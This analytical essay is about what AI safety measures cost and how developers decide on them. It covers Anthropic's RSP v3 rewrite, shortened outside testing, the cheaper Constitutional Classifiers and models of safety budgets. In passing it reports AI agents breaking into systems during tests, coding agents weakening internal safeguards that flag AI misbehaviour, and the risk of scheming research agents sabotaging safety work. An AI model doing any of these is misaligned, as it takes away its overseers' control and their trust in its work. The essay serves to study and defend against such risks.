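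The milder incidents led to the broader restriction, perhaps because it was easy to adopt. It affected tests rather than products, and the company could impose it at once. The main drawback is probably less realistic testing, because a model may behave differently on a simulated website. Outside pressure had also grown. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies, Anthropic had briefed the White House, and the White House Accord was ten days old. Anthropic hasn't published the cost of the suspension or linked the decision to its competitive position.

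### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that it would pause development if it couldn't install the protections a more capable model required. Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February, dropped this implied commitment. Anthropic also no longer promises to reach the fourth RAND security level unilaterally, and only recommends it for the whole industry. It kept the ASL-3 protections it already had.

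Anthropic wrote that it might be impossible for one company to implement the strongest safeguards in the old policy. It cited RAND's judgment that the security level meant to stop the world's most capable attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. It also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of proving that a model is dangerous. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it cannot make a strong argument that the risk is low. But the slower laboratory studies that could show a high risk have given ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish.

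According to Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that a model would cross the next thresholds within two years. He thought the only plausible ways to have protection against state-backed attackers by then were to pause, potentially for years, or to prioritize security so heavily that the effect would be much the same. A delay of years would exceed even the 12 months at the top of the range in Plan C. He also thought that some companies close behind would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity.

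Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop, which would have badly damaged the company for little visible public benefit. Karnofsky therefore felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the capabilities in question or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgments as a result, but outsiders can't easily check this.

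With ASL-3, by comparison, Anthropic applied the stricter standard without knowing whether the model needed it, and could do so because the safeguards were affordable and nearly ready. When the next step may take years, a company has a strong reason to wait for proof of danger, which these tests have not provided. A burdensome safeguard can therefore distort the decision about whether it is needed.

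Karnofsky concluded that a policy works best when its goals are ambitious but achievable, as jailbreak resistance had been. Protection against states was so far out of reach that staff had little idea what to do next and had to choose between long shots and ordinary incremental work. The new policy requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic reports on but doesn't treat as binding. Karnofsky wants as much risk reduction as possible for a given amount of harm to the business. He thinks a policy that burdens the business heavily for modest benefits also takes safety staff away from more important work and turns colleagues against safety measures in general.

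The rewrite is dated 24 February, the day Mythos Preview went into wider internal use. The accompanying Risk Report covered no model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview may have affected the timing of the rewrite, but it can't have prompted the idea, because Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025 and staff had seen drafts months before it took effect.

### The dispute over the promise

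In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes the sharpest objection, that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, including when they decided whether to support the company. Anthropic's defenders can point to a clause in the second version of the policy that allowed weaker safeguards, but only if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is now prepared to cross such a threshold first.

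He also quotes an exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, scolded a critic for doubting that the policy contained clear conditions for a pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding on the company.

Anthropic's staff conceded part of this in their replies. Drake Thomas wrote that employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and that this showed poor judgment. But Thomas considers the new version an improvement, because precise thresholds written years in advance led the company to work on the wrong things. Thomas also wishes that critics would examine the contents of the new reports. Fellow employee Sam Bowman said that the company had misjudged how governments and rivals would behave. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer,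 denied that the change was a U-turn and told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor noted that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

Little of the argument is about whether Anthropic should have kept the policy. Habryka, for example, thinks the old version was unworkable and Anthropic was right to drop it, but that the company should still answer for having made the promise. Mowshowitz also prefers an open retreat to a quiet one. He worries about later decisions, because public goals are weaker than commitments when a company least wants to meet them, and Anthropic may invest less in precautions without the threat of having to stop. Karnofsky answers that embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews are still a strong incentive, and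 that few people at the company had ever put the old commitments above everything else.

Williams and Freund, two researchers at the research organization GovAI, were critical of the change at first and became more favorable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they expect it to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They think a pause would have been a credible alarm, and doubt that a report admitting to high risk while defending a release would cause the same reaction. They also point out that Anthropic used to begin with a high level of protection and could lower it if rivals did less, whereas it now begins with a lower level and raises it if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

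Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have added less burdensome promises, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. They also find its push for regulation weaker than its own argument demands, because a company that says it can't bear the burden of safeguards alone should want rules that bind its rivals too. Comparing the alternatives changed their overall view. Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, or kept it on paper and used the exception for rivals' behavior, which would have tempted it to understate the risk it was adding. They prefer open revision to either, and they value the new reports on internal models, although Anthropic still largely evaluates itself.

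Karnofsky predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this, and Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost. The August pauses have since partly tested both positions, but they lasted only weeks and halted only part of the training. Anthropic's also followed actual break-ins, and no threshold in its policy required it.

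### Days instead of weeks

Developers often let outside organizations test a model for dangerous abilities before release. This much cheaper safeguard also became more limited in 2026. In July, some testers said they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Many also had to share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits.

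Axios doesn't report which developers shortened their testing or by how much on average, and it gives no developer's reason. It links the shorter testing to the race to get new models to market, which is plausible, since waiting for test results can delay a release. But testing was also becoming more expensive for the testers, so some evaluations would have shrunk even if developers had allowed the same number of weeks. Harder tests use more computing power. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, also said a client wanted a test built on serious, unpublished software flaws, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each.

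According to Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, testers get short windows and limited access because developers let them in voluntarily. Testers who depend on a company's goodwill can't easily insist on more time. Anthropic was much more generous after its summer incidents. It gave METR access to employees and records and an initial eight weeks to investigate, with the option of an extension. But investigating past incidents doesn't hold up the next release, so the company could offer two months with little effect on its schedule.

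Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should test models during training, because a capable misaligned model could cause harm well before the public gets it. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened during a safety test. Testing during training might also be a better use of testers' time than adding weeks before release, and it might delay the release less.

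### How far cost explains the decisions

Several of these measures have a known or estimated duration:

| Measure | Time involved | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Review before internal use of Mythos Preview | 24 hours | Adopted |
| Discarding part of a training run | 3 days of training | Accepted |
| Halting riskier training environments | Several weeks | Accepted, for part of the training |
| Freezing changes to training environments | About a month | Accepted |
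| Outside testing before release | Weeks | Cut to days in some cases, according to testers |
| Protection against state-backed attackers | Potentially years | Became a recommendation for the industry |

Anthropic accepted delays of up to about a month and refused one that might have lasted years. These durations aren't strictly comparable, because a month without changes to training tasks sets a company back much less than a month without training. But the gap between a month and several years is too large for this to matter much. Outside testing doesn't fit this pattern. It takes a few weeks, which is within the range Anthropic accepted elsewhere, but it can delay the release itself, and can do so again with every new model. The people who want it also have no authority inside the company.

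Preparation also mattered. Anthropic started early on ASL-3 but hadn't rehearsed its review of Mythos Preview. Protection against state attackers couldn't have been ready in time through any sacrifice that Karnofsky thought the company should make.

Anthropic's changes to its cybersecurity tests are the clearest evidence that cost is not the whole explanation. Before July, the company had largely relied on a single layer of defense in those tests and mostly reviewed a sample of the records afterwards. Within about a month of the incidents, it had installed real-time monitoring and stronger isolation. Nothing suggests that these measures became cheaper that summer. By the company's account, its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations until OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in prompted it to look for similar cases. Outside pressure and a new view of the danger seem to have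 led the company to adopt measures that it had not adopted before, despite their low price.

How serious people think a risk is also affects what they will give up to reduce it. Karnofsky didn't think that the catastrophic risk from AI systems in February 2026 was high, so years of delay didn't seem worthwhile to him. Anthropic's leaders were convinced that Mythos Preview posed a real danger of cyberattacks, and they gave up general sales of the model even though no rule required it.

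A handful of cases can't show how much of this is due to cost. Nearly all of them come from one company, and they are known because the company announced them or testers complained. A developer that turns down a cheap safeguard usually leaves no public record, so the list probably overstates how often developers adopt cheap safeguards. The accounts of cost also come mostly from people defending a decision they had already made.

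The effect of cost is also hard to separate from other causes. Protection against states was the most expensive safeguard, but it was also the least feasible, the most dependent on government help and the one aimed at models that didn't yet exist. Any of these might have been enough to stop it. To tell them apart, a researcher would need two decisions that differed only in the cost of the safeguard, and these cases don't include such a pair.

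## Lowering the cost before the decision arrives

Anthropic was able to put its ASL-3 protections in place in May 2025 partly because it had begun work on them before any of its models needed them. Work that a developer finishes ahead of a decision still takes money and staff time, but it doesn't delay the decision. If the team behind the two-month safeguard in the opening example had done six weeks of the work beforehand, only two or three weeks would remain, and even a developer that allows only one month for safety work could install it.

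### What a developer can do in advance

The code, data and trained staff that a technique needs are mostly fixed costs, which a developer can pay before it has a new model to protect. OpenAI cut its alignment work from about nine months for GPT-3 to about three by late 2022 by reusing data and code, as Leike explains in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. Preparing early reduces the time-to-deployment tax. The developer still pays the same development tax on the first model, only sooner, but each later model that reuses the material costs less.

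Leike warns against assuming this trend will continue, because at some point the same techniques will stop working on more capable models, and speeding up the old process will then save nothing. For example, once models do tasks whose results people struggle to judge, developers will want AI systems to help with the judging. The infrastructure for that was still under development when Leike wrote.

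Even simple techniques take work to set up. *What's the short timeline plan?*, an essay by a member of Apollo Research, considers a laboratory that expects to build human-level AI within a few years and won't accept a delay of more than three months. One of the essay's main recommendations is to monitor models for signs of scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals their developers don't share. A basic monitor adds almost nothing to the cost of running a model, but somebody has to collect data to train and test it, then adjust it until it catches the right cases without too many false alarms. The essay recommends that every laboratory have a full team for this. It adds that if good monitors turn out to be hard to build, developers need to know soon, while they can still put more effort into them.

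Staff are hard to add at short notice. The workweeks OpenAI recorded as contributions to safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The company linked the rise to new hires, transfers and the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in. People who move into safety work after an incident have to learn the job while others wait for their results.

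A developer can also make a technique cheaper to run. This takes research, which first raises the development tax, but it then lowers the performance tax for as long as the technique is in use.

Building a safety measure into the normal training process lowers the time-to-deployment tax, because the measure doesn't have to interrupt training later. OpenAI had to install some of its measures in the middle of training. According to *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI discovered in July that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July it shut down the service that ran its training environments, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. Reinforcement learning dropped sharply while teams reworked their projects to fit the restrictions. They would have had less to rework if they had designed for restricted environments from the start. OpenAI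 has since moved safety work earlier in development and requires stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training.

Checks during training also reduce how much work a developer has to throw away. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* recommends auditing a model at several points in its fine-tuning, the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. When an audit finds a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause, goes back to a version from before the problem and tries again. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview and lost three days of training. The essay acknowledges that corrections could waste far more work, with large parts of a training run discarded each time.

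Retraining a model until it passes the same tests also risks selecting one that passes them but is still misaligned, and the risk grows with each attempt. According to the essay, a developer with many different checks, all excellent, could plausibly repeat the process thousands of times without weakening them much. With only two or three checks, a handful of attempts could be too many. A developer that wants to correct its model quickly therefore needs a wide range of checks before training begins.

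OpenAI's experience in August suggests that developers can also prepare by having other work ready for the hardware. On 7 August the company restricted Astra to more secure environments. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but researchers used more on other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. This lowers the development tax because expensive chips don't stand idle, although the restricted model still arrives late.

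Testing a safeguard on the previous model lowers the time-to-deployment tax by exposing faults before the deadline. Anthropic plans to do this with its 24-hour review. *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a harder test, in which researchers who know all of a developer's checks build a misaligned model to get past them. They can do this with a model that already exists. If their model gets through, the developer has time to improve the checks. Catching it is only weak evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways. A new model may also fail in ways its predecessor never did, as OpenAI found with its long-running model. The developer still has to test the new model, but a procedure that has worked before makes this faster.

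The last thing to prepare is the evidence for the people who decide. Anthropic's Risk Reports and OpenAI's Safeguards Reports include a good deal of evidence that doesn't depend on the newest model, such as how often a safeguard blocks harmless requests or how long it withstands skilled attackers. Staff can collect this early and leave only the new model's results until the end, which again shortens the time to deployment. Leaders can also decide in advance which results would justify a delay. *What's the short timeline plan?* says a better version of its plan would state how much risk the developer expects, which risks it would take and how large its safety budget is. There is little evidence on how many days such preparation saves.

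### How Anthropic's classifiers became cheaper

Researchers have measured the running cost of several versions of Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic uses to block weapons-related content. The "constitution" is a list of rules about what a model may and may not help with. The rules allow explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but forbid helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. An AI model uses the rules to write many examples of allowed and forbidden requests and answers, and a program rephrases and translates them for variety. Anthropic then trains language models to tell the two kinds apart. To cover a new danger, staff can change the rules and generate new examples instead of building another system.

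The original design had two classifiers, one for the user's request and one for the main model's answer. The second updated its estimate of harm after every token (a word or part of a word) the model wrote, so it could stop a harmful answer partway through.

An early prototype of Anthropic's classifiers held up well in more than 3,000 hours of attacks by outside testers. But it refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power, as Anthropic acknowledged when it announced the method on 3 February (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). The research paper, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), describes an improved version built on a smaller model, with rules about chemical weapons. In automated tests, a model with these classifiers refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers increased the computing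 power needed to run the model by 23.7% and refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

The successor came out about a year later, in January 2026. It adds roughly 1% to the computing power and refuses 0.05% of real traffic, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare it with the old design and two intermediate ones:

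| Design | Computing power (old design = 100) | Refusals on real traffic | Serious weaknesses found per million test attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer (old design) | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe first, larger classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

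The first change replaced the two classifiers with one that judges each answer together with the request. Testers then found less than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt, but the cost rose by half because a larger model now had to read the answers.

Two improvements then cut the cost by a factor of 5.4. A newer model and a more efficient pipeline made the main classifier about three times cheaper. The team also had a smaller classifier, about a third as expensive, read all the traffic and pass only the most suspicious 10% or so to the main one. Frequent false alarms from the smaller classifier were acceptable because each one only led to a second check.

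By then the small classifier accounted for about 77% of the total cost, so the team replaced it with a linear probe, which adds very little computation. As a model writes, it calculates large sets of internal numbers called activations, which it normally uses once and discards. The probe estimates harm from a weighted sum of these numbers. In an example by Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the main classifier, and the final decision combines both scores.

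The saving follows from a short formula:

cost = cost of the first check + (share passed on × cost of the main classifier)

If running the main classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the small classifier takes about 0.33 units and passes 10% of traffic to the main classifier, for a total of 0.43. The probe takes almost no compute and passes on 5.5%, for a total of about 0.055. Using the probe instead of the small classifier therefore reduces compute eightfold, which matches the measured reduction.

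The drop in refusals is harder to interpret. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran the old design themselves, its refusal rate was only 0.073%, which would make the drop about a third. The two measurements of the old design used different models and rules, so it isn't clear where the rest of the improvement came from. The final step, from the small classifier to the probe, saved computing power but slightly increased refusals.

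Testers found one serious weakness in the cheapest design in about 198,000 attempts. At the old design's rate, they would have found about four. A difference that small could be luck, so the tests don't prove that the cheapest design is also the strongest. But they make it unlikely that Anthropic saved money by making the protection much weaker. No tester found a method that defeated the final system on all eight target questions.

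In Leike's terms, the performance tax fell from about 24% to about 1%. The 1% figure is for Claude Opus 4, and the same classifiers would add a larger percentage to the cost of running a cheaper model. The development tax rose, since the paper has 29 authors, though only some were core contributors. Some of what the team needed already existed. Sharma and colleagues had pointed out that their labeled examples could also train other safeguards, including linear probes. A year later, the team trained its probe on about a quarter of the examples it had generated with the same method, and found that using more made no difference. It also reused the earlier procedure for testing and scoring attacks.

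The probe saved more computing power than any other change, but it added a small task to every release. It reads the activations of one particular model, so Anthropic has to train a new probe for each model it wants to protect. A separate classifier reads only text and is easier to move to a new model.

A year is longer than most of the leads estimated for 2026. A developer that waited until the decision to start this research would have had to use the expensive version or none. Anthropic instead made its classifiers cheaper while already using them to protect its models.

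### Research that more people can't speed up

A developer short of time might do a year's research in a month by putting many more people on it, if the research splits into separate pieces. For example, fifty people can test a model in fifty languages at once. But some research is serial, meaning each step needs the result of the one before, so adding people speeds it up much less.

Suppose a technique needs 100 person-months of work. Researchers can divide 88 of these among themselves however they like. The other 12 consist of four studies of three months each, and nobody can design one until the previous one is finished. If *P* is the parallel work in person-months, *n* the number of people doing it and *S* the length of the serial part in months, then

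shortest time = the larger of *S* and *P* / *n*

Increasing the number of people on the parallel work from eight to 88 shortens that part from 11 months to one, but the whole project still takes 12 months. A developer with only three months can't finish it, however many people it assigns. If it had completed three of the four studies earlier, it could finish in time with about 30 people on the parallel work.

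The distinction also affects which research is worth doing. Some researchers justify work that makes AI more capable by arguing that it helps safety even more. Suppose the decision is 13 months away, and such a project would complete all 88 person-months of parallel work but bring the decision forward by two months. The developer would then have only 11 months for a series of studies that takes 12, so it would be worse off even though most of the work was done.

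Research on how current models behave can mostly be done in parallel, while the search for the right concepts, such as a theory of how an AI system comes to have goals, mostly has to be done in sequence. Mathematics and physics have sometimes needed a new generation, trained on an imperfect theory, before anyone saw how to replace it, and money doesn't shorten that process much. A good deal of alignment research falls between the two.

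Some work on practical safeguards must also be done in sequence. Anthropic's classifier team ran its final design on real traffic for a month before reporting the refusal rate, and each new design addressed a cost or weakness found in tests of an earlier one.

People who agree that theory is slow disagree about what to do. Some would start on the theory immediately, because nobody will be able to make up the time later. *Putting up Bumpers* accepts that a deep understanding of alignment could easily take many years, but concludes that developers should mostly do without it for the first human-level systems. It recommends building several largely independent ways to catch a misaligned model, using existing methods. Different teams can work on these at the same time, which suits a developer with a short lead.

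This plan depends on known methods being able to detect misalignment, which, according to the essay, will probably become less likely once AI systems reason much better than human experts. Deeper research may then be necessary after all, but the essay's forecast is that AI systems will be able to do much of it by that time.

### The case for leaving research to AI

If AI will soon do research quickly and cheaply, a developer that pays people to do it now will spend more than if it waited. Later research can also study the model that the decision is about, whereas research done today may produce techniques that no longer apply by then.

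OpenAI's figures from November 2026 show this kind of labor improving quickly. In October, its agents, working without human help, completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, EconoTimes reported. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the models may have improved less than these figures suggest. Researchers value the help. In a survey of 101 people, the typical respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

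Some evidence suggests that whole companies are speeding up. METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that its models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance explained about 80% of the current acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check much of the reasoning.

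Making late research ten times faster, however, would speed up a safeguard's delivery by much less. Suppose a safeguard needs four weeks of coding and experiments, then four weeks for staff to install it, try it on real traffic and decide whether to rely on it. If AI does the first part ten times faster, the total falls from eight weeks to 4.4, which is less than twice as fast. OpenAI expects the same pattern in its own research, where the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and limit further progress.

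Installing a safeguard may be one of those tasks. Between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote code for running models and serving them to users. Classifiers that screen live traffic need that kind of code. OpenAI also reported in September that over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

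Then people have to check the results. In October OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, and the next day it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The Rundown AI suggests that a surge of AI research could create a similar burden of checking. Mathematics is easier to check than safety research because a computer can verify a formal proof, while no program can verify that a monitor will catch a kind of misbehavior nobody has seen yet.

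Trust is a bigger problem when the research is about AI safety, because a misaligned model would have a reason to do it badly. According to *Putting up Bumpers*, a developer that reaches this point with misaligned research agents either knows it can't trust them and loses the use of its best tools, or trusts them and risks sabotage that no one notices. In a milder case, OpenAI disclosed in an October incident report that two of its coding agents had weakened internal safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior.

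*What's the short timeline plan?* also relies on AI labor, and imagines an AI system compressing 100 years of human safety research into less than a year. But the plan requires that the first AI to substantially speed up this research isn't scheming successfully. A developer can't rely on that same AI to establish this, so the methods for checking the first AI researchers have to exist before they start work.

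Some of these objections will last longer than others. Agents' success on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, so objections based on their failure rate in late 2026 may soon be out of date. Writing code to serve a model could become routine for them. The problem of trust remains as agents improve and may get worse; OpenAI expects that more capable systems could become harder to monitor.

### Choosing what to do early

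A developer can't prepare everything, so it should start with work that is slow, reusable for later models and hard to hand over to AI. Methods for checking AI researchers meet all three conditions. Isolated training environments are also a good choice because they remain useful when a new model arrives and, although agents can write much of the code, every research team has to change how it works.

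Training a probe for a particular model can wait, because the training is quick and the next model will need a different probe. The labeled examples and the training code should be ready beforehand. Large sets of similar experiments, such as trying hundreds of variations of a training method, can also wait if a computer can score the results, because AI agents will probably run them more cheaply in a year.

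Theoretical research is slow and difficult to delegate, and nobody knows whether a particular theory will apply to later models. But if it does, it may apply to all of them, which is a reason to keep some people working on theory for years, even at a developer that expects to rely mainly on monitoring and testing.

When the conditions conflict, slowness should usually count most. A developer that prepares a safeguard it never needs wastes some money and staff time. If it puts off a quick task, it can pay extra to finish it later. But if it needs a year of serial research and hasn't begun by the time of the decision, it has to accept a year's delay or go ahead without the result.

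## Judging readiness with numbers

Research that makes a safeguard cheaper matters most when it leads a developer to adopt a safeguard it would otherwise have refused. Simple arithmetic can estimate how often that will happen. All the inputs in the following example are assumptions and don't describe any real technique or company. Readers with better figures can use those instead.

### One safeguard, before and after

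A developer is considering a monitor that checks its AI agents' actions before they take effect. The agents have to wait for the monitor, which slows the company's work. Earlier research could have made it faster and easier to install:

| Assumption | Without the research | With the research |
|---|---|---|
| Time to install | 1 month | 0.5 months |
| Slowdown while in use | 20% | 5% |
| How long the slowdown lasts | 10 months | 10 months |
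| Total cost | 3 months | 1 month |

The original monitor takes 1 + (0.2 × 10) = 3 months in total, and the alternative takes 0.5 + (0.05 × 10) = 1 month. As in the earlier example, a developer with a four-month lead, a one-month reserve and a willingness to use half of the rest has a safety budget of 1.5 months. The original monitor exceeds that budget, so it isn't ready. The alternative fits, and is ready if it also works on the new model and the staff can install it before the decision.

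The developer has only half a month to spare. If installation takes a month instead of half a month, the total delay rises to 1.5 months, which uses the whole budget. The same happens if the slowdown turns out to be 10%, or if the company keeps the monitor for 20 months. Any two of these errors together would exceed the budget.

### The leads at which the research matters

The cheapest way to see when the research changes the decision is to find the shortest lead at which the developer can afford each version:

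shortest affordable lead = reserve + cost / share

The developer needs a lead of 1 + 3/0.5 = 7 months to use the original monitor, and 1 + 1/0.5 = 3 months to use the less time-consuming one. With a lead of less than three months, it can't use either. With more than seven, it would have used the original anyway, though the research still saves two months. So the research changes the decision only when the lead is between three and seven months.

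The researchers have to start before anyone knows what the lead will be. If the lead is equally likely to fall anywhere from zero to 12 months, the chance that it falls within the four-month range is 4/12, or one third. Suppose the monitor lowers the probability of a catastrophe by 4 percentage points, from 20% to 16%. The expected gain from the research is then a third of 4, or about 1.3 points. The 4 points should include any effect of the delay itself, which can also reduce danger, as in Gan's calculation of the value of a month.

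The result depends heavily on which leads are plausible. *Distillation of the AI2040 Alignment Roadmap*, a summary of the detailed version of Plan C, gives a range of one to 12 months. If every lead in that range is equally likely, the chance is 4/11, or 36%. Greenblatt's earlier range of two to nine months makes it 57%. If the lead is certain to be under three months, the chance is zero, and researchers would need to make the monitor cheaper still. The relevant lead in each case is the one the company's leaders believe they have, because they will act on that belief even if it is wrong.

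Someone deciding whether to fund the research should also consider whether it would happen anyway. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* raises this question about safety work that companies have a commercial reason to do themselves. If there is a 50% chance that the developer's own engineers would have made the monitor equally efficient in time, the funder's expected contribution is about 0.7 points instead of 1.3.

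### Changing the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the range of leads at zero to 12 months.

| Assumption changed | Budget with a four-month lead | Leads at which the research matters | Chance that it matters | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 months | 3 to 7 months | 33% | 1.3 points |
| Reserve of two months | 1 month | 4 to 8 months | 33% | 1.3 points |
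| Reserve of three months | 0.5 months | 5 to 9 months | 33% | 1.3 points |
| Developer will spend all of the rest | 3 months | 2 to 4 months | 17% | 0.7 points |
| Developer will spend a quarter | 0.75 months | 5 to 13 months | 58% | 2.3 points |
| Developer will spend a tenth | 0.3 months | 11 to 31 months | 8% | 0.3 points |
| One chance in four that the monitor fails on the new model | 1.5 months | 3 to 7 months | 33% | 1 point |

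A larger reserve moves the range without making it wider or narrower. With three months in reserve, the developer in the example no longer has time for the monitor that causes the shorter delay, but the research now matters at leads of seven to nine months, where it didn't before. These two effects cancel out when every lead is equally likely, but a larger reserve makes the research less valuable if short leads are more likely than long ones.

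Research to make the monitor cheaper is most likely to change the decision, with a 61% chance, when the developer will spend about 27% of what it has above its reserve. A developer that will spend all of that amount can often afford the original monitor, so a cheaper one seldom changes the decision. A developer that will spend only a tenth can rarely afford either version.

With a four-month lead, a developer that will spend only a tenth has a budget of about nine days. *Ten people on the inside*, by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, considers companies with little willingness to spend on safety and recommends research now on techniques that a developer could implement on a low budget. Shlegeris has since become less enthusiastic about relying on a few employees to install techniques that need few resources, and relatively more interested in pushing companies to give up more for safety.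 In the example, the developer installs the monitor only if someone both reduces the time it requires and persuades the leadership to allow more time. At a four-month lead, a developer that will spend only a tenth doesn't have enough time for even the less time-consuming monitor, and one that will spend half doesn't have enough for the original.

Leaders may also change their minds as they learn more. According to the Plan C roadmap, a company should pause for longer if there is evidence that AI systems are scheming, and for less time if competition is closer. A share that the leadership agreed on a year earlier is therefore only provisional.

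The expected gain falls in proportion to the chance of failure, but the table leaves out part of the loss. If the monitor doesn't work and nobody notices, the developer has lost a month of its lead for nothing and may have skipped another safeguard because it trusted this one. The monitor could realistically fail under new conditions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) tested probes and language-model classifiers for detecting cyber misuse, and concluded that both still have difficulty with inputs that differ from those they were developed on.

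### Choosing among several techniques

So far the monitor has had the whole budget to itself. In practice, several safeguards compete for the same 1.5 months. Suppose there are three, again with invented figures:

| Technique | Cost | Reduction in the probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 month | 3 points |
| B | 0.5 months | 2 points |
| C | 1.5 months | 4 points |

C is the most effective single technique, but it uses the whole budget and saves only 4 points. A and B together also use the whole budget but save 5, so the developer chooses them.

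Now suppose researchers halve the time C takes, to 0.75 months. The developer then has time for B and C, which together take 1.25 months and save 6 points. A and C would save 7 points but take 1.75 months, which is too long for the developer's schedule. The research therefore gains the developer only 1 point, because C saves 4 points but replaces A, which saved 3.

The gain also doesn't rise smoothly as C becomes cheaper:

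| Cost of C | Best choice | Total reduction | Gain from the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 month | A and B | 5 points | None |
| More than 0.5 months, up to 1 month | B and C | 6 points | 1 point |
| Up to 0.5 months | A and C | 7 points | 2 points |
| Nothing | A, B and C | 9 points | 4 points |

A research team could cut the time C takes by 30%, to 1.05 months, without changing what the developer does. Cutting another 0.05 months would then add a full point. The research adds the full 4 points only if C takes no time, because A and B already use the whole time budget.

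A larger time budget can have the same effect as research that makes a technique faster to apply. If the leadership agreed to spend two thirds of the time left after the reserve instead of half, the budget would be two months. The developer could then use both B and C without the research on C and save the same 6 points. A fifth month of lead would have the same effect. Shlegeris points out that making a developer more capable can therefore increase the time it spends on safety, though he expects the effect to be weaker than it looks because advances spread to competitors.

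Ranking the techniques by points saved per month and choosing from the top can miss the best combination. With their original time requirements, B saves 4 points per month, A saves 3 and C saves about 2.7. If two months are available, the developer would choose B and A, which save 5 points and leave half a month unused. B and C would save 6. With only a few candidates, the developer can compare every combination that fits.

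This calculation assumes that the developer wants as much risk reduction as it can get for its budget. Shlegeris thinks this describes a company that is concerned about catastrophe but short of time. It can also describe a less concerned company whose safety-minded staff have enough influence to choose safeguards up to a fixed total cost. The assumption fits poorly when the pressure to adopt safeguards comes from regulators, the public or poorly informed employees, because the company will then choose what satisfies them. If a regulator insists on A, making C cheaper may not get anyone to install it.

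### When savings don't add up

The totals above also assume that the risk reductions from different techniques add up, which is only approximately true even if the techniques work independently. With an initial risk of 20%, A alone might remove 15% of that risk, B 10% and C 20%. A and B together then leave 20% × 0.85 × 0.9 = 15.3%, a reduction of 4.7 points, while B and C leave 14.4%, a reduction of 5.6 points. Halving the cost of C is therefore worth 0.9 points instead of 1, a minor correction.

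Overlap between the techniques is a much bigger problem. Suppose B catches only misbehavior that C would also catch, so that B and C together save 4 points, the same as C alone. A and B, which together save 5, are still the best choice, and halving the cost of C gains nothing. Overlap between A and B, however, can make the research more valuable. If they saved only 3 points together, the developer would choose C alone at its original cost, saving 4, and halving that cost would let it add B and save 6.

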